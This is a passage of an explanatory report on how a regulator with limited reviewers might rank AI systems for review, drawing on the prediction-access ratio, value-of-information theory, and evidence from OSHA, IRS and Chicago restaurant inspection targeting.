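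### More reviews or a better signal?

A regulator with some money to spare can hire more reviewers or improve the signal. Perdomo (2023), in *The Relative Value of Prediction in Algorithmic Decision Making*, introduced a measure for comparing the two, the prediction-access ratio:

prediction-access ratio = gain from a small increase in capacity / gain from a small improvement in prediction

Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues use a version of the ratio that measures gains by the rise in the catch rate and improvements in prediction by the increase in explained variance. A ratio of 2 means that one more percentage point of capacity raises the catch rate twice as much as one more point of explained variance. The regulator should then add capacity unless a point of it costs more than twice as much as a point of explained variance.

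In the worked example with r = 0.3, raising capacity from 10% to 11% allows two more reviews. The next systems on the list each have about a 17% chance of having a serious problem, so the two reviews add an average of about 0.34 serious problems found. Raising explained variance from 9% to 10% adds about 0.155 with the same 20 reviews. The increase in capacity therefore adds about 2.2 times as many as the increase in explained variance.

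The paper's results depend on how much capacity and how good a signal the agency already has:

- When capacity is very small compared with the base rate and the signal has at least some value, the ratio becomes very large. With r = 0.3, it rises from about 2.2 at a capacity of 10% to about 17.5 at a capacity of 1%, or two reviews.
- In a wide middle range, the ratio is at least 1. The authors prove this for explained variance between 15% and 85% and a base rate between 3% and 50%, as long as capacity is no larger than the base rate. They prove it for larger capacities too, up to 50%, if explained variance is between 20% and 50% and the base rate is at least 15%.
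- At the two extremes, the ratio falls toward zero and better prediction wins. One extreme is a signal with almost no value. The other is an almost perfect signal combined with a capacity equal to the base rate, where the last few errors are all that prevents a complete catch.

The paper calls prediction a "first and last-mile effort". For 200 systems and 20 reviews, the first mile ends when the signal explains only about 2% of the variance (r of about 0.14), which is where the ratio passes 1. The last mile starts above 99%, which no signal for AI systems is likely to reach. A regulator should therefore get a signal if it has none, but once that signal is moderately useful, it should generally look for more reviewers.

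This is compatible with Taylor and Russell's point that a test is most useful when a company can hire only a few applicants. In their tables, with r = 0.3 and a base rate of 10%, 14% of reviews find a problem when capacity is 50%, 22% when it is 10%, and 25% when it is 5%. So having a signal helps each review more when reviews are scarce. The prediction-access ratio is about improving the signal further, which helps only in the reviews that the regulator carries out, and two reviews can't find more than two problems even with a perfect signal.

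Perdomo gets a similar result when the aim is to maximise total benefit rather than the number of cases found. If benefits vary a lot between cases and capacity is below 5%, his ratio is roughly r divided by capacity, and at least a quarter of that. For r = 0.3 and a capacity of 2%, the ratio is between about 4 and 15. He measures improvements in r, not in explained variance, so his numbers aren't directly comparable with those above.

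Larger changes can give a different impression from small ones. With r = 0.3 and 20 reviews, the expected number of finds is 4.3. Doubling the reviews to 40 raises it to 7.4, while doubling the correlation to 0.6 instead raises it to 7.8. The results are close, but the first change adds 10 percentage points of capacity and the second adds 27 percentage points of explained variance.

The ratio also compares a one-point gain in capacity with a one-point gain in explained variance, though the two need not be equally hard to achieve. Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues repeat their simulations assuming that capacity costs four times as much. Improving prediction is then the better choice in more situations, but expanding capacity is still better when capacity is very small. For AI, the difference in costs could be even larger.

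### The German unemployment study

Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues used German employment records to test whether the theory holds outside the normal model. An employment office wants to know which newly registered jobseekers will still be out of work a year later, so it can help them early. The data covered 274,515 jobseekers whose unemployment began between 2010 and 2015, and about 15% of the cases lasted longer than a year. The researchers trained a model on cases from 2010 and 2011 to predict how long people would stay unemployed, using their demographic details, work history and most recent job. They tested it on cases from 2015.

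The model, a CatBoost model that combines many decision trees, explained 15% of the variance, equivalent to a correlation of about 0.39. An office that could look closely at 10% of jobseekers would have caught 28% of the long-term cases, and one that could look closely at 25% would have caught 56%. An earlier study of German data found almost the same catch rates, 29% and 58%.

These results are better than the normal model predicts. With the same explained variance and base rate, its formula gives catch rates of only 23% and 47%. The real durations were far from a bell curve, with many short spells and a long tail, so explained variance was an imperfect guide to how well the predictions picked out the worst cases. The model underestimated the signal here, but the error could go the other way for AI systems.

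Because the predictions were imperfect, an office with just enough capacity for the 15% of jobseekers most at risk would have needed another 25 percentage points of capacity to catch three quarters of them. It would have had to look at about 40% of all jobseekers.

The researchers also calculated prediction-access ratios for steps of 10 percentage points. With the trained model, expanding capacity helped more than improving prediction over a wide range, as the theory suggests. Starting from no predictions, improving prediction helped more once capacity was at least 10%. Below that, expanding capacity helped more, even though the office was choosing people at random. The theory for tiny steps doesn't show this, because a large step from almost no capacity makes a large difference. The lead author told AIhub that the conditions in which expanding capacity helps more seemed even broader in practice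 than in theory.

A simple rule did nearly as well as the complex model. The researchers built a decision tree that sorts people with at most four questions and fits on one sheet of paper. They report that its explained variance was 5% lower and its catch rate 1% to 8% lower, depending on capacity. An office could make up the difference by looking at somewhat more people, and caseworkers could understand why the rule had picked someone. But the complex model had a larger advantage in telling long spells of unemployment apart, which matters if an office wants to find the very worst cases.

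Fischer-Abaigar, Aiken and colleagues (2026), in *On the Meta-Design of Allocation Problems*, returned to German records to find out which information about jobseekers helped most. They sorted the information into five groups and added the groups one at a time. People's past dealings with the employment agency accounted for most of the gain, and the other groups added little. They think a simple rule based on that history might be enough, though they didn't test new kinds of information such as interviews.

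A regulator of AI systems could face the same problem. Training compute, benchmark averages and perplexity all mainly track general capability, so a score that combines them may predict little better than the best of the three. Information about a system's safeguards or its access to tools might add more, since it concerns a different part of the risk.

### What the model assumes, and what very unequal harm would change

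The normal model assumes that the signal is equally informative across the whole range of risk, but real signals may not be. User complaints, for example, could separate mediocre products from good ones but contain no information about dangerous capabilities. The overall correlation might be 0.3 even though the signal catches no more of the worst systems than the lottery does. A regulator should therefore check how a signal performs at the top of the ranking instead of relying on one correlation for all systems.

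Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues also assume that a false alarm does no harm beyond using up a place. This is reasonable for a jobseeker who gets extra help he didn't need, but an unnecessary review of an AI system can delay a sound product and occupy its developer's staff. Perdomo warns that his results don't carry over to interventions that can hurt the people selected, and that the results hold only if the planner knows the costs and can estimate the effects well.

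The model also leaves out time. *The Hidden Cost of Waiting for Accurate Predictions* (2025) studies a planner who watches people for longer to predict better, while some of them suffer the bad outcome. Predictions about individuals improve, but the average quality of the ranking doesn't necessarily improve. A regulator that collects months of data on a system before deciding whether to review it takes a similar risk. The model also doesn't account for developers who manipulate the signal.

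The most important assumption in the worked example may be that every serious problem counts equally. Harm from AI systems could be heavy-tailed, with a few systems causing most of the damage. That wouldn't necessarily change the catch rate. Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues show that their formula still holds if outcomes follow a log-normal distribution, a skewed curve that often fits incomes, because taking logarithms preserves the ranking. But the regulator would gain much more from catching some problems than others.

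Suppose that harm is log-normal, that the worst 10% of systems cause 76% of it, and that r is the correlation between the signal and the logarithm of harm. The 20 reviewed systems would then account for 10% of the harm if chosen by lottery, about 25% if chosen using a signal with r = 0.3, and about 39% with r = 0.5. The last two shares are somewhat higher than the catch rates of 22% and 32%, so the catch rate slightly understates the value of a weak signal.

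Unequal harm also makes improving the signal more valuable relative to adding reviews. With r = 0.3, the prediction-access ratio falls from 2.2 when every problem counts equally to 1.7 when the worst 10% of systems cause 76% of the harm. If they cause 96% of it, the ratio is about 1.1, so the two investments are almost equally useful.

Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues found a shift in the same direction in data on 4,694 Ethiopian households. They simulated a programme that could either give cash to more households or survey more of them to learn which were poor. When they counted the poor households reached, paying slightly more households helped far more than surveying slightly more. At typical costs ($13 for a survey, $100 for a payment), a programme that surveyed 20% of households and paid 5% divided its budget about right. When they gave more weight to payments that reached the very poorest,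 the same programme should have spent more on surveys and less on payments, and a new programme should have spent much of its initial budget on surveys.

When a few systems could do most of the damage, the average number of problems found is also a poor guide to how safe the regulator is. In the normal model, the riskiest of the 200 systems has a 10% chance of review under a lottery, about 32% with r = 0.3 and about 54% with r = 0.5. The weaker signal roughly triples the chance of reviewing that system, but it still goes unreviewed about two times out of three.

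## When is a cheap signal worth its cost?

Even a weak signal can roughly double the number of problems a regulator finds, but the regulator still has to decide whether it is worth paying someone to run the tests, chase up the disclosures or read the complaints for all 200 systems. Decision theory has a standard way to calculate the highest price worth paying for a signal. That price is often zero for a single system, but usually higher for a ranked list.

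### How to calculate the value of a signal

The value of information is the expected improvement in the outcome of a decision from seeing a signal before deciding. Howard Raiffa and Robert Schlaifer set out the calculation in 1961, and Ronald Howard developed it in *Information Value Theory* (1966). Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, write it in essentially this form, where u is the payoff from an action:

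value of a signal = E[max E(u | signal)] − max E(u)

The first term is the average payoff from seeing the signal and then taking the best action for that result. The second is the payoff from the best action chosen without the signal. The signal's value can't be negative for someone who uses it correctly, because they can always ignore it.

Guo and colleagues consider a physician deciding whether to do a biopsy. The physician scores 1 for a biopsy that finds disease, 0 for an unnecessary one, and a fixed score in between for not doing a biopsy. With the middle score set at 0.5, they use hospital records and chest X-rays to estimate that the information about each patient could raise the average score by about 0.12, or roughly a quarter.

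An intensive review of an AI system, like a biopsy, is worth doing only when a serious problem is likely enough. Suppose a review costs 5% of the loss it would avert if it found a serious problem. The review is then worth its cost only if the chance of such a problem is above 5%. If a system has a 2% chance, the regulator shouldn't review it without further information.

Now suppose the regulator can run a cheap test that flags 60% of bad systems and 40% of good ones. By Bayes' rule, a flag raises the chance of a problem from 2% to:

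(0.02 × 0.60) / (0.02 × 0.60 + 0.98 × 0.40) = 3.0%

That is still below 5%. The regulator would skip the review whatever the result, so the test is worth nothing.

A test that flags 60% of bad systems but only 10% of good ones raises the chance that a flagged system is bad from 2% to 10.9%, which is enough to justify a review. The regulator catches a bad system in 1.2% of cases (2% × 60%) and pays for a review in 11%. Since a review costs 5% of the loss from a missed bad system, the test is worth 1.2% − 5% × 11% = 0.65% of that loss. Perfect information would be worth 2% × 95% = 1.9%, since the regulator would review only bad systems. In this example, a test has value only if it flags bad systems at least 2.6 times as often as good ones.

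De Lara and Gossner (2019), in *Payoffs-Beliefs Duality and the Value of Information*, prove that a signal has value if and only if some result that could occur would make a currently best action no longer best. If the system had a 10% chance of a problem, the regulator would review it by default, so a signal would help only if it could justify skipping the review. A system that passes the better test would have a 4.7% chance of a problem, which is just low enough to skip the review, so that test would be worth 0.25% of the loss. The weaker test would again be worth nothing.

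### Why a little information can be worthless

Roy Radner and Joseph Stiglitz generalised this point in 1984, showing that under certain conditions the first small amount of information has no marginal value. Chade and Schlee (2001), in *Another Look at the Radner-Stiglitz Nonconcavity in the Value of Information*, restate the conditions: the possible states of the world and signal results are finite in number, the probabilities of those results change smoothly as the amount of information rises from zero, and a person with almost no information acts almost as they would with none.

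If a small amount of information is worthless but a larger amount is useful, its value must rise at an increasing rate somewhere in between. Chade and Schlee explain that buyers therefore won't buy small quantities, and that a slight change in price can make them switch from buying nothing to buying a lot.

This can be true even though a very weak signal still improves the choice of systems in the screening model. The table shows why. It gives the value of testing one system, as a share of the loss a review would avert, assuming that a review costs 5% of that loss and the test is equally accurate for good and bad systems.

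| Accuracy of the test | Value if the chance of a problem is 2% | Value if the chance is 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 50% (useless) | 0 | 0 |
| 60% | 0 | 0.95% |
| 70% | 0 | 1.90% |
| 80% | 0.54% | 2.85% |
| 90% | 1.22% | 3.80% |
| 100% | 1.90% | 4.75% |

If the prior risk is 2%, a test has no value until its accuracy passes 72%. If the prior risk is 5%, the regulator is indifferent between reviewing and not reviewing, so any evidence settles the decision, and the test's value rises as soon as its accuracy exceeds chance.

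A regulator that can review 20 of 200 systems that look alike is also indifferent about which ones it reviews. It will do 20 reviews whatever happens, and each system has the same 10% chance of a problem, so swapping one for another doesn't change how many problems it expects to find. Any evidence that one system is riskier than another is then a reason to swap. Chade and Schlee point out that the Radner-Stiglitz result can fail when several actions tie for best before the evidence arrives, as they do here.

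The weak signal is valuable here because reviewers are scarce. If a review costs 5% of the loss averted by finding a problem, reviewing all 200 systems would be worthwhile, and a regulator with enough staff would do so. A signal with a correlation of 0.2 would then help only by ruling out reviews of systems whose chance of a problem falls below 5%. In the normal model, it would rule out about ten, and the saving would be worth less than a tenth of one find. With only 20 reviews, the same signal leads to 1.4 more finds.

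De Lara and Gossner use insurance to show how the value of a small amount of information depends on the decision. Someone who is confident that insurance isn't worthwhile gains nothing from slightly better information about the risk. Someone torn between buying and not buying gains in proportion to how far the news shifts the estimated risk. Someone who will buy anyway, and is only choosing how much cover, gains in proportion to the square of that shift, so news that moves the estimate half as far is worth a quarter as much. A regulator deciding whether a review should last five weeks or six is like the person choosing cover, so a weak signal will help it very little.

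The indifference also weakens once the regulator knows something about the systems. If an existing signal ranks them well, adding a weak one will mostly change decisions about systems near the cut-off.

### Rare but telling signs

The Radner-Stiglitz result also depends on how people measure the amount of information. *A tight sufficient condition for Radner-Stiglitz nonconcavity in the value of information* (De Lara and Gilotte, 2007) gives a condition on the signal alone. If the expected change in belief becomes negligible relative to the amount of information as that amount approaches zero, the first small amount of information has no marginal value, whatever the decision maker's preferences.

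Whitmeyer (2024), in *Call the Dentist! A (Con-)Cavity in the Value of Information*, measures the amount of information in a signal by how far the signal is expected to move beliefs, for example by the reduction in entropy (a standard measure of uncertainty). If the buyer gets the most useful signal for each amount of information, the first small amount always has a positive marginal value, and later increases never add more than earlier ones. If the buyer instead gets the least useful signal, small amounts are almost always worthless.

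The most useful small signal can be one that rarely appears but is very informative when it does. Suppose whistleblowers report 1% of bad systems and 0.01% of good ones. If a system has a 2% prior chance of being bad, a tip raises that chance to 67%. The signal is worth only about 0.02% of the loss because it misses 99% of bad systems. That is still more than the test that flags 60% of bad systems and 40% of good ones, which is worth nothing for this system.

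De Lara and Gossner obtain a similar result for news that arrives as occasional events. Even a confident person gains from watching for such events if a single one would change their decision. Incident reports can work this way, since one serious incident can justify a review that nobody would otherwise have commissioned.

### The break-even price for 200 systems

In the worked example, a signal with a correlation of 0.2 raises the expected number of finds from 2 to 3.4. The regulator has to collect the signal for all 200 systems, so the gain per system is 1.4 / 200, or about 0.7% of the loss that one find averts. The signal is worth collecting only if it costs less than that per system.

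| Correlation r | Extra finds compared with a lottery | Break-even price per system, as a share of the loss one find averts |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.3% |
| 0.2 | 1.4 | 0.7% |
| 0.3 | 2.3 | 1.2% |
| 0.5 | 4.5 | 2.2% |
| 1 | 18 | 9% |

To turn these percentages into money, we need to know what a find is worth. Nobody knows this, but the regulator's willingness to pay for reviews implies a minimum. At $300,000 a review, a lottery costs $3 million per find, so a regulator that thinks the lottery is worth running must value a find at $3 million or more. It should then be willing to pay about $22,000 per system for a signal with r = 0.2, or $4.3 million in total. If reviews cost $600,000, the break-even price doubles to about $43,000 per system.

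Many signals cost far less than $22,000. An estimate of training compute costs almost nothing, so it would be worth collecting even with a correlation of 0.1. A custom test that takes specialists a week per system could easily cost more than $22,000, and a regulator should want evidence that its correlation is well above 0.2 before buying it.

These prices are averages, and the first signals the regulator buys are worth more than the last. Suppose it collects the signal for only 100 systems, picked at random, and reviews the 20 riskiest of those. It finds 3.1 problems on average, which is 1.1 more than if it chose the 20 by lottery. Collecting the signal for the other 100 systems finds only about 0.35 more problems. So each of the first 100 signals is worth about 1.1% of the loss averted by finding a problem, and each of the second 100 is worth about 0.35%. If a signal costs 0.5% of that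 loss, the regulator should buy it for some systems but not all.

### Signals that overlap

How much a regulator should pay for a second signal depends on what it adds to the first. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) defines this marginal value as the value of having both signals minus the value of having only the first. In the paper's main model, where a person receives a recommendation from an AI system, the marginal value falls as the AI's information overlaps more with the person's.

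In the screening model, overlap between signals can quickly erase the gain from adding a second one. Suppose the regulator has a signal with r = 0.3 and considers adding one with r = 0.2. If their errors are independent, the combined signal has a correlation of about 0.35 with true risk, and the second signal adds half a find. If the two signals have a correlation of 0.5 with each other, the second adds only 0.05 finds. At a correlation of two thirds it adds nothing, because everything it reveals about risk is already in the first signal. A regulator that already has training compute should therefore spend little on perplexity or a general capability score, since all three mainly track capability.

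Guo and colleagues prove that an ideally rational decision-maker gains nothing from a signal computed from data they already have. An index that only combines benchmark scores the regulator has on file therefore adds no information, though it may help busy staff use those scores.

Signals with independent errors can be worth more together than the sum of their separate values. Amin and colleagues imagine a disease that affects 0.1% of patients. A doctor and an AI system each flag 70% of the sick and 1% of the healthy. One flag raises the chance of disease to only 6.5%, but two independent flags raise it to 83.1%. If treatment requires high certainty, each opinion may be useless alone but very valuable when combined with the other.

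The same applies to the weak test from the single-system case, which flags 60% of bad systems and 40% of good ones. Two such tests with independent errors are still worthless, because two flags raise the chance of a problem from 2% to only 4.4%, which is too low to justify a review. Three flags raise it to 6.4%, which is high enough, so three tests together are worth about 0.1% of the loss, even though a regulator that judged each test separately would buy none of them.

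People can easily mistake overlapping signals for independent ones. If the three tests are really the same test, three flags leave the chance at 3%, but someone who treats them as independent will believe it is 6.4% and order a review that isn't worthwhile. Amin and colleagues call this mistake correlation neglect and show that it can make an informative signal harmful, because people count the shared evidence twice.

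### Stopping too soon and buying too little

A free signal can also change how much people investigate afterwards. Chen, Lin and Huang (2026), in *Does AI Help or Harm?*, model someone who receives free advice from an AI system, decides how much more information to buy, and then acts. They measure the quality of the final action separately from the cost of the investigation. Free advice never lowers the average quality of the final action when there are only two possible states, such as "serious problem" and "no serious problem", but it can when there are three or more.

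In their example, a doctor decides whether to treat a patient. Treatment is worth 3 in severe cases (10% of patients), 1 in mild cases (30%), and -3 in the remaining 60%, whom it harms. Without advice, the doctor orders tests costing 0.244 per patient and achieves an average result of 0.364 before subtracting that cost. An AI system then identifies every severe case perfectly. The doctor treats those patients, decides that testing the others is no longer worth the cost, and leaves the mild cases untreated. The average result falls 17.6% to 0.300, but the doctor comes out ahead because there are no tests to pay for.

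A regulator looking for several kinds of fault could have the same problem. A reliable test for hacking skill might lead staff to stop investigating the systems that pass it, including some with lesser faults that a broader check would have found. This would save staff time but leave the public exposed to those faults. Chen and colleagues recommend that organisations track how much follow-up work people do after receiving advice, as well as their final decisions. The worked example avoids this problem because it has a yes-or-no question and a fixed number of reviews.

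People also seem to buy too little information when it is cheap. In *Choosing and Using Information in Evaluation Decisions*, Coffman, Kostyshak and Saygin (2025) recruited 3,200 people online to judge whether job candidates had scored in the top half on a maths and science test. Each evaluator saw a short profile and the share of men and women in the pool who had done so, which was either 40% or 60%. Half the evaluators could then buy up to five signals per candidate at 5 cents each, while the other half had to look at all five. Each signal was positive for 75% of strong candidates and 25% of weak ones.

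One in ten evaluators received a bonus, which was $7 for a correct judgement and 50 cents for a wrong one. For a candidate from a 60% group, the first signal raised the chance of a correct judgement from 60% to 75%. This added about 98 cents to the expected bonus, almost 20 times the signal's price. Someone maximising their expected earnings would always have bought at least three signals, but evaluators bought only 2.3 on average and none in 25% of cases. Evaluators who could choose which signals to buy made mistakes in 25% of cases, compared with 16% for those who had to see them all.

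Saving time doesn't explain the result, because the researchers gave people a small chore for every signal they skipped, and the evaluators who could choose took about three minutes longer overall. Part of the explanation may be that the next signal can look worthless on its own. After one positive signal about a candidate from a 60% group, a negative one only brings the chance back to 60%, so the judgement stays the same unless a second negative signal follows. Someone who looks only one step ahead will stop too early, for much the same reason Radner and Stiglitz gave. But this can't explain why people bought no signals at all.

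The evaluators who bought no information also had the initial ratings that most needed correcting. An irrelevant comparison between men and women influenced those ratings about twice as much as it influenced the initial ratings of people who went on to buy information. Online volunteers playing for a few dollars may behave differently from professional regulators, but the experiment is a reason to make some cheap checks compulsory instead of leaving them to each reviewer's judgement.

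### When nobody knows the size of the loss

All these prices depend on the loss averted by finding a problem. For AI systems, that loss could be anything from a minor embarrassment to a disaster. The next table shows how much the regulator should pay for each of the two tests at different assumed losses, using the earlier example of a single system with a 2% chance of a problem and assuming that a review costs $500,000.

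| Loss averted by a find | Review pays above | Value of the weak test (flags 60% of bad, 40% of good) | Value of the better test (flags 60% of bad, 10% of good) |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5 million | 10% | $0 | $5,000 |
| $10 million | 5% | $0 | $65,000 |
| $25 million | 2% | $98,000 | $245,000 |
| $50 million | 1% | $0 | $45,000 |

Both tests are worth most when the estimated harm is $25 million, where the regulator is undecided about whether to review the system. At $50 million it should review the system unless the evidence is reassuring, and the weak test is worthless again because even a pass leaves the chance of a problem above 1%, which is high enough to justify a review. A higher estimate of the harm therefore doesn't always make a signal more valuable.

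Medical researchers have a way to report a test's usefulness without settling on one loss, called a net-benefit curve. They calculate the following for a range of thresholds t, where t is the chance of a problem above which a review pays:

net benefit = share of systems correctly flagged − share wrongly flagged × t / (1 − t)

The second term converts false alarms into the number of finds needed to offset them. At a threshold of 5%, for example, 19 false alarms offset one find. For the better test, the net benefit per 1,000 systems is 11.0 finds at a threshold of 1%, 10.0 at 2%, 6.8 at 5% and 1.1 at 10%. Reviewing every system scores 10.1 at 1%, zero at 2% and below zero at higher thresholds, while reviewing none always scores zero. Using the better test therefore beats both alternatives at any threshold between 0.9% and 10.9%. With reviews at $500,000, those thresholds correspond to losses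 between about $4.6 million and $56 million, so people whose estimates of the loss differ within that range can still agree to use the test.

When the payoffs are uncertain, Guo and colleagues similarly suggest valuing a signal across a class of decision problems. If one signal is worth at least as much as another in all of them, the regulator can prefer it without estimating the loss. The better test beats the weak one by this standard because it catches as many bad systems with fewer false alarms. The whistleblower's tip and the better test can't be ranked this way. The test is worth far more when the loss is $10 million, but when the loss is $2 million, a review is worth its cost only if the chance of a problem is above 25%, and only the tip can raise it that high.

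## What have inspectors in other fields gained from targeting?

The gains from targeting described so far were calculated using a bell curve and 200 hypothetical systems. Inspectors of workplaces, restaurants and factories have real records, and in two of the best-studied cases researchers estimate that choosing targets well doubles or triples what an inspection achieves. But most of these estimates come from simulations, and there is less evidence from inspectors' actual work.

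### Workplace safety in the United States

The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) enforces US workplace safety rules. It has jurisdiction over about 8 million workplaces and the staff, even with help from state agencies, to visit fewer than 1% of them. From 1999 to 2014 it ran a programme called Site-Specific Targeting, which combined a risk signal with a lottery:

- Each year OSHA surveyed 60,000 to 80,000 workplaces in hazardous industries about their injuries in the previous calendar year.
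- The next year it put the roughly 3,500 workplaces with the highest injury rates on a primary list, and the next 7,000 or so on a secondary list.
- Each area office entered the number of inspections it could manage, and software picked that many workplaces at random from the office's primary list. An office that finished its primary list moved on to the secondary one.

The lottery let researchers compare inspected workplaces with similar ones that had not been drawn. Johnson, Levine and Toffel (2023), in *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting*, found that an inspection led to 2.4 fewer serious injuries (those that keep someone off work) over the next five years, a fall of 9%. The Conversable Economist blog post *Improving Regulatory Targeting* (2024) quotes their estimate that each inspection brought a social benefit of roughly $125,000, about 35 times what it cost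 OSHA.

The researchers then estimated how many injuries OSHA would have averted with the same number of inspections and a different way of choosing.

| Workplaces OSHA would have inspected | Injuries averted, compared with the actual programme |
|---|---|
| Those with the most injuries over the past four years | 1.9 times as many |
| Those with the most predicted injuries | 2.1 times as many |
| Those with the largest predicted reduction from an inspection | 2.2 times as many |

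Johnson and colleagues based the two predictions on each workplace's location, industry, size, earlier inspections and injury records. They trained their models on a random half of the 16,141 lottery entries, checked them on the other half, and repeated this with 250 different splits. They then applied the results to the rest of OSHA's lists. The doubling is therefore a gain over a programme that already concentrated on dangerous workplaces.

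The simple four-year rule achieves three quarters of the extra benefit of the best rule. Conversable Economist suggests that this is because injury rates vary a lot from year to year, so a single bad year can put a fairly safe workplace on the list, while a bad four-year record probably means a lasting problem. The machine-learning models predicted the number of injuries, while OSHA ranked workplaces by injuries per 100 full-time workers. So some of the models' gain may come from sending inspectors to larger workplaces, where a visit could take longer.

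The 9% estimate makes the effect of an inspection look more certain than it is. *A Randomized Controlled Trial of Workplace Health and Safety Inspections*, a summary by Arnold Ventures, which supported the research, reports the analysis that the researchers had specified in advance. Workplaces that the lottery picked had 3% fewer serious injuries over about four years, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.07). OSHA inspected only about 80% of them, so the effect per inspection was 4%, or 0.8 injuries. This figure is conservative, because OSHA later inspected 24% of the comparison workplaces too. The published estimate is probably higher because it adjusts for those later inspections and covers a longer period. Even preventing 0.8 injuries would justify the $3,400 cost of an inspection, since the benefit would be about $43,000 at the researchers' figure of about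 $53,500 per serious injury.

A separate trial, reported in Peto, Hoesly and colleagues (2016), *Evaluation of the Occupational Safety and Health Administration's Site-Specific Targeting Program*, found no statistically significant effects. The Department of Labor, which funded the work, says the trial included 2,520 worksites, about a sixth of the number of lottery entries in the other study. Peto and colleagues note that their result makes a large effect unlikely but doesn't rule out a smaller one.

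Johnson and colleagues also relied on employers' own injury reports, although the results were similar when they excluded workplaces that OSHA had cited for poor record-keeping. In their estimates for the new rules, they assumed that uninspected workplaces wouldn't react to the change. They found no sign that workplaces near the old cut-offs had reacted to those cut-offs.

A ranking can't direct inspectors to workplaces that aren't on the list. *OSHA's Site-Specific Targeting Program Has Limitations on Targeting and Inspecting High-Risk Worksites* (2012), an audit by the Labor Department's Office of Inspector General, concluded that the programme left out some of the industries and worksites with the most serious injuries.

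OSHA doesn't seem to have adopted the predictive models. According to ISHN's *OSHA Updates Inspection Program For Workplaces With Highest Injury, Illness Rates* (2025), the agency's updated programme still directs inspectors to the workplaces with the highest reported rates.

### Highest risk or largest reduction?

One rule in the table sends inspectors to the workplaces where they expect the most injuries, and another sends them where an inspection should prevent the most. Suppose workplace A will have 20 serious injuries and an inspection would prevent 5% of them, while workplace B will have 10 and an inspection would prevent 20%. A is more dangerous, but an inspection there would prevent one injury, while an inspection at B would prevent two. Johnson, Levine and Toffel (2024), in *Making Workplaces Safer Through Machine Learning*, agree that a regulator that wants to improve safety should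 in theory choose B.

In practice the two rules performed almost equally, at 2.1 and 2.2. One likely reason is that inspections prevent a roughly similar percentage of injuries in many workplaces. If the figure were 9% everywhere, the workplaces with the most injuries would also have the largest reductions, and both rules would produce the same list. Another likely reason is that reductions are much harder to predict than injuries. Nobody can observe the same workplace both with and without an inspection, so researchers can't check an individual prediction of the reduction. They can check predicted injuries, which explained 68% of the variation in the half of the data set aside for testing, equivalent to a correlation of about 0.82.

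When Johnson and colleagues tested both rules on the lists for 2007 to 2010, the rule based on predicted injuries did slightly better. Selecting a workplace for inspection averted about 0.8 to 1.0 serious injuries a year under that rule and 0.6 to 0.7 under the other. The margins of error overlap, so it's unclear which rule is better. The benefits were much the same when the researchers trained the models only on the lists for 2001 to 2006, so OSHA could have obtained similar benefits with the data it had at the time.

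For an AI system, the quantity to rank by would be:

expected harm averted = chance of a serious problem × chance that the review finds it × chance that someone then fixes it × harm if nobody does

Suppose one system has a 40% chance of a serious problem, but its developer has already released the model for anyone to download, so a finding would have only a 10% chance of leading to an effective fix. Another system has a 15% chance of a problem and a developer that would fix it 80% of the time. If reviewers find every problem and the possible harm is equal, a regulator ranking by risk alone would review the first system and avert 4% of that harm on average, while reviewing the second would avert 12%.

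Few regulators could estimate all four numbers for 200 systems. The OSHA result suggests they don't always need to, and that a good estimate of risk can do as well as a rough estimate of harm averted. But a regulator should adjust the ranking where the chance of a fix or the scale of the harm clearly differs between systems.

### Tax audits

The choice of target matters much more in tax audits. According to Conversable Economist, the US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) gives a lot of weight to how easily it can prove wrongdoing. It audits many low-income recipients of the Earned Income Tax Credit because its computers can easily spot mistakes in their returns. These audits often succeed but bring in little money, and the burden of answering them falls on people with low incomes.

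The post compares this with ten audits of people who earned more than $10 million, where perhaps nine find nothing and the tenth brings in $500,000. If ten audits of low-income taxpayers found errors worth $3,000 each in eight cases, the success rate would be 80% instead of 10%, but the total would be only $24,000, about a twentieth as much. These figures are all hypothetical, and the post doesn't measure how much money the IRS gains from its selection methods. The example is a useful warning about choosing a goal, because an agency that judges its auditors by how often they find something will push them towards easy cases.

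AI reviewers could come under the same pressure. Missing paperwork for a small company's chatbot is easier to find than a hidden capability in a leading model, so a regulator could raise its success rate by reviewing more chatbots from small companies.

### Restaurants in Chicago

Chicago has more than 15,000 food businesses and about three dozen inspectors. In 2015 the city started using a statistical model to help decide which businesses to visit first. According to the City of Chicago's *Food Inspection Forecasting*, the goal is to find critical violations sooner, typically food kept at an unsafe temperature. The city still makes routine visits to every business, so the model affects only their order.

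The city's analysts trained the model on 17,075 inspections from September 2011 to April 2014. To test it, they took 1,637 inspections that staff had carried out in the usual order in September and October 2014, and reordered them so that the businesses it rated riskiest came first. Inspectors had found critical violations in 258 of these inspections. The first half of the inspections included 141 of the 258 (55%) in the usual order and 178 (69%) in the model's order. A random order would have averaged 50%. The model's order would have reached the violators about seven days earlier on average, although it would have reached some of them later.

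In the screening model used earlier for AI systems, catching 69% of problems with half the inspections corresponds to a correlation of about 0.3. By that measure the signal was fairly weak, similar to the one in the worked example.

Kannan, Shapiro and Bilgic (2019), in *Hindsight Analysis of the Chicago Food Inspection Forecasting Model*, re-examined the city's data and code. The city had sorted its inspectors into six groups by how often they cited critical violations, from 41% of inspections in the strictest group to 2% in the most lenient. The paper found that the model's strongest predictor was which group had last inspected the restaurant. In the model, a last visit from the strictest group rather than the most lenient multiplied the odds of a critical violation by about 17, with all else equal. An actual critical violation at the last inspection multiplied the odds by only 1.5. In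 the test, the model put all 99 restaurants last visited by the strictest group among the first 234 inspections.

In *Fair Decision-Making for Food Inspections*, Singh, Shah and colleagues (2021) looked at restaurants that inspectors from more than one group had visited, and concluded that the groups differed because of the inspectors, not the restaurants. They take the variable to mean the inspector making the current visit, whereas Kannan and colleagues take it to mean the inspector who made the previous visit. On either reading, part of the risk score reflects how strict an inspector is rather than how dangerous the kitchen is.

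The strictest group of inspectors worked mainly in the north and centre of the city, so the model brought forward inspections there and delayed them elsewhere. In two of the city's nine areas, inspectors would have taken at least ten days longer than average to find critical violations.

The simulated order may also be impossible to follow, because the strictest inspectors would have to make their visits first while their colleagues waited. Singh and colleagues warn that gains estimated without accounting for such limits may be illusory. They suggest giving each inspector a list of restaurants and using the model only to sort that list. This gives up some of the speed but treats areas more equally.

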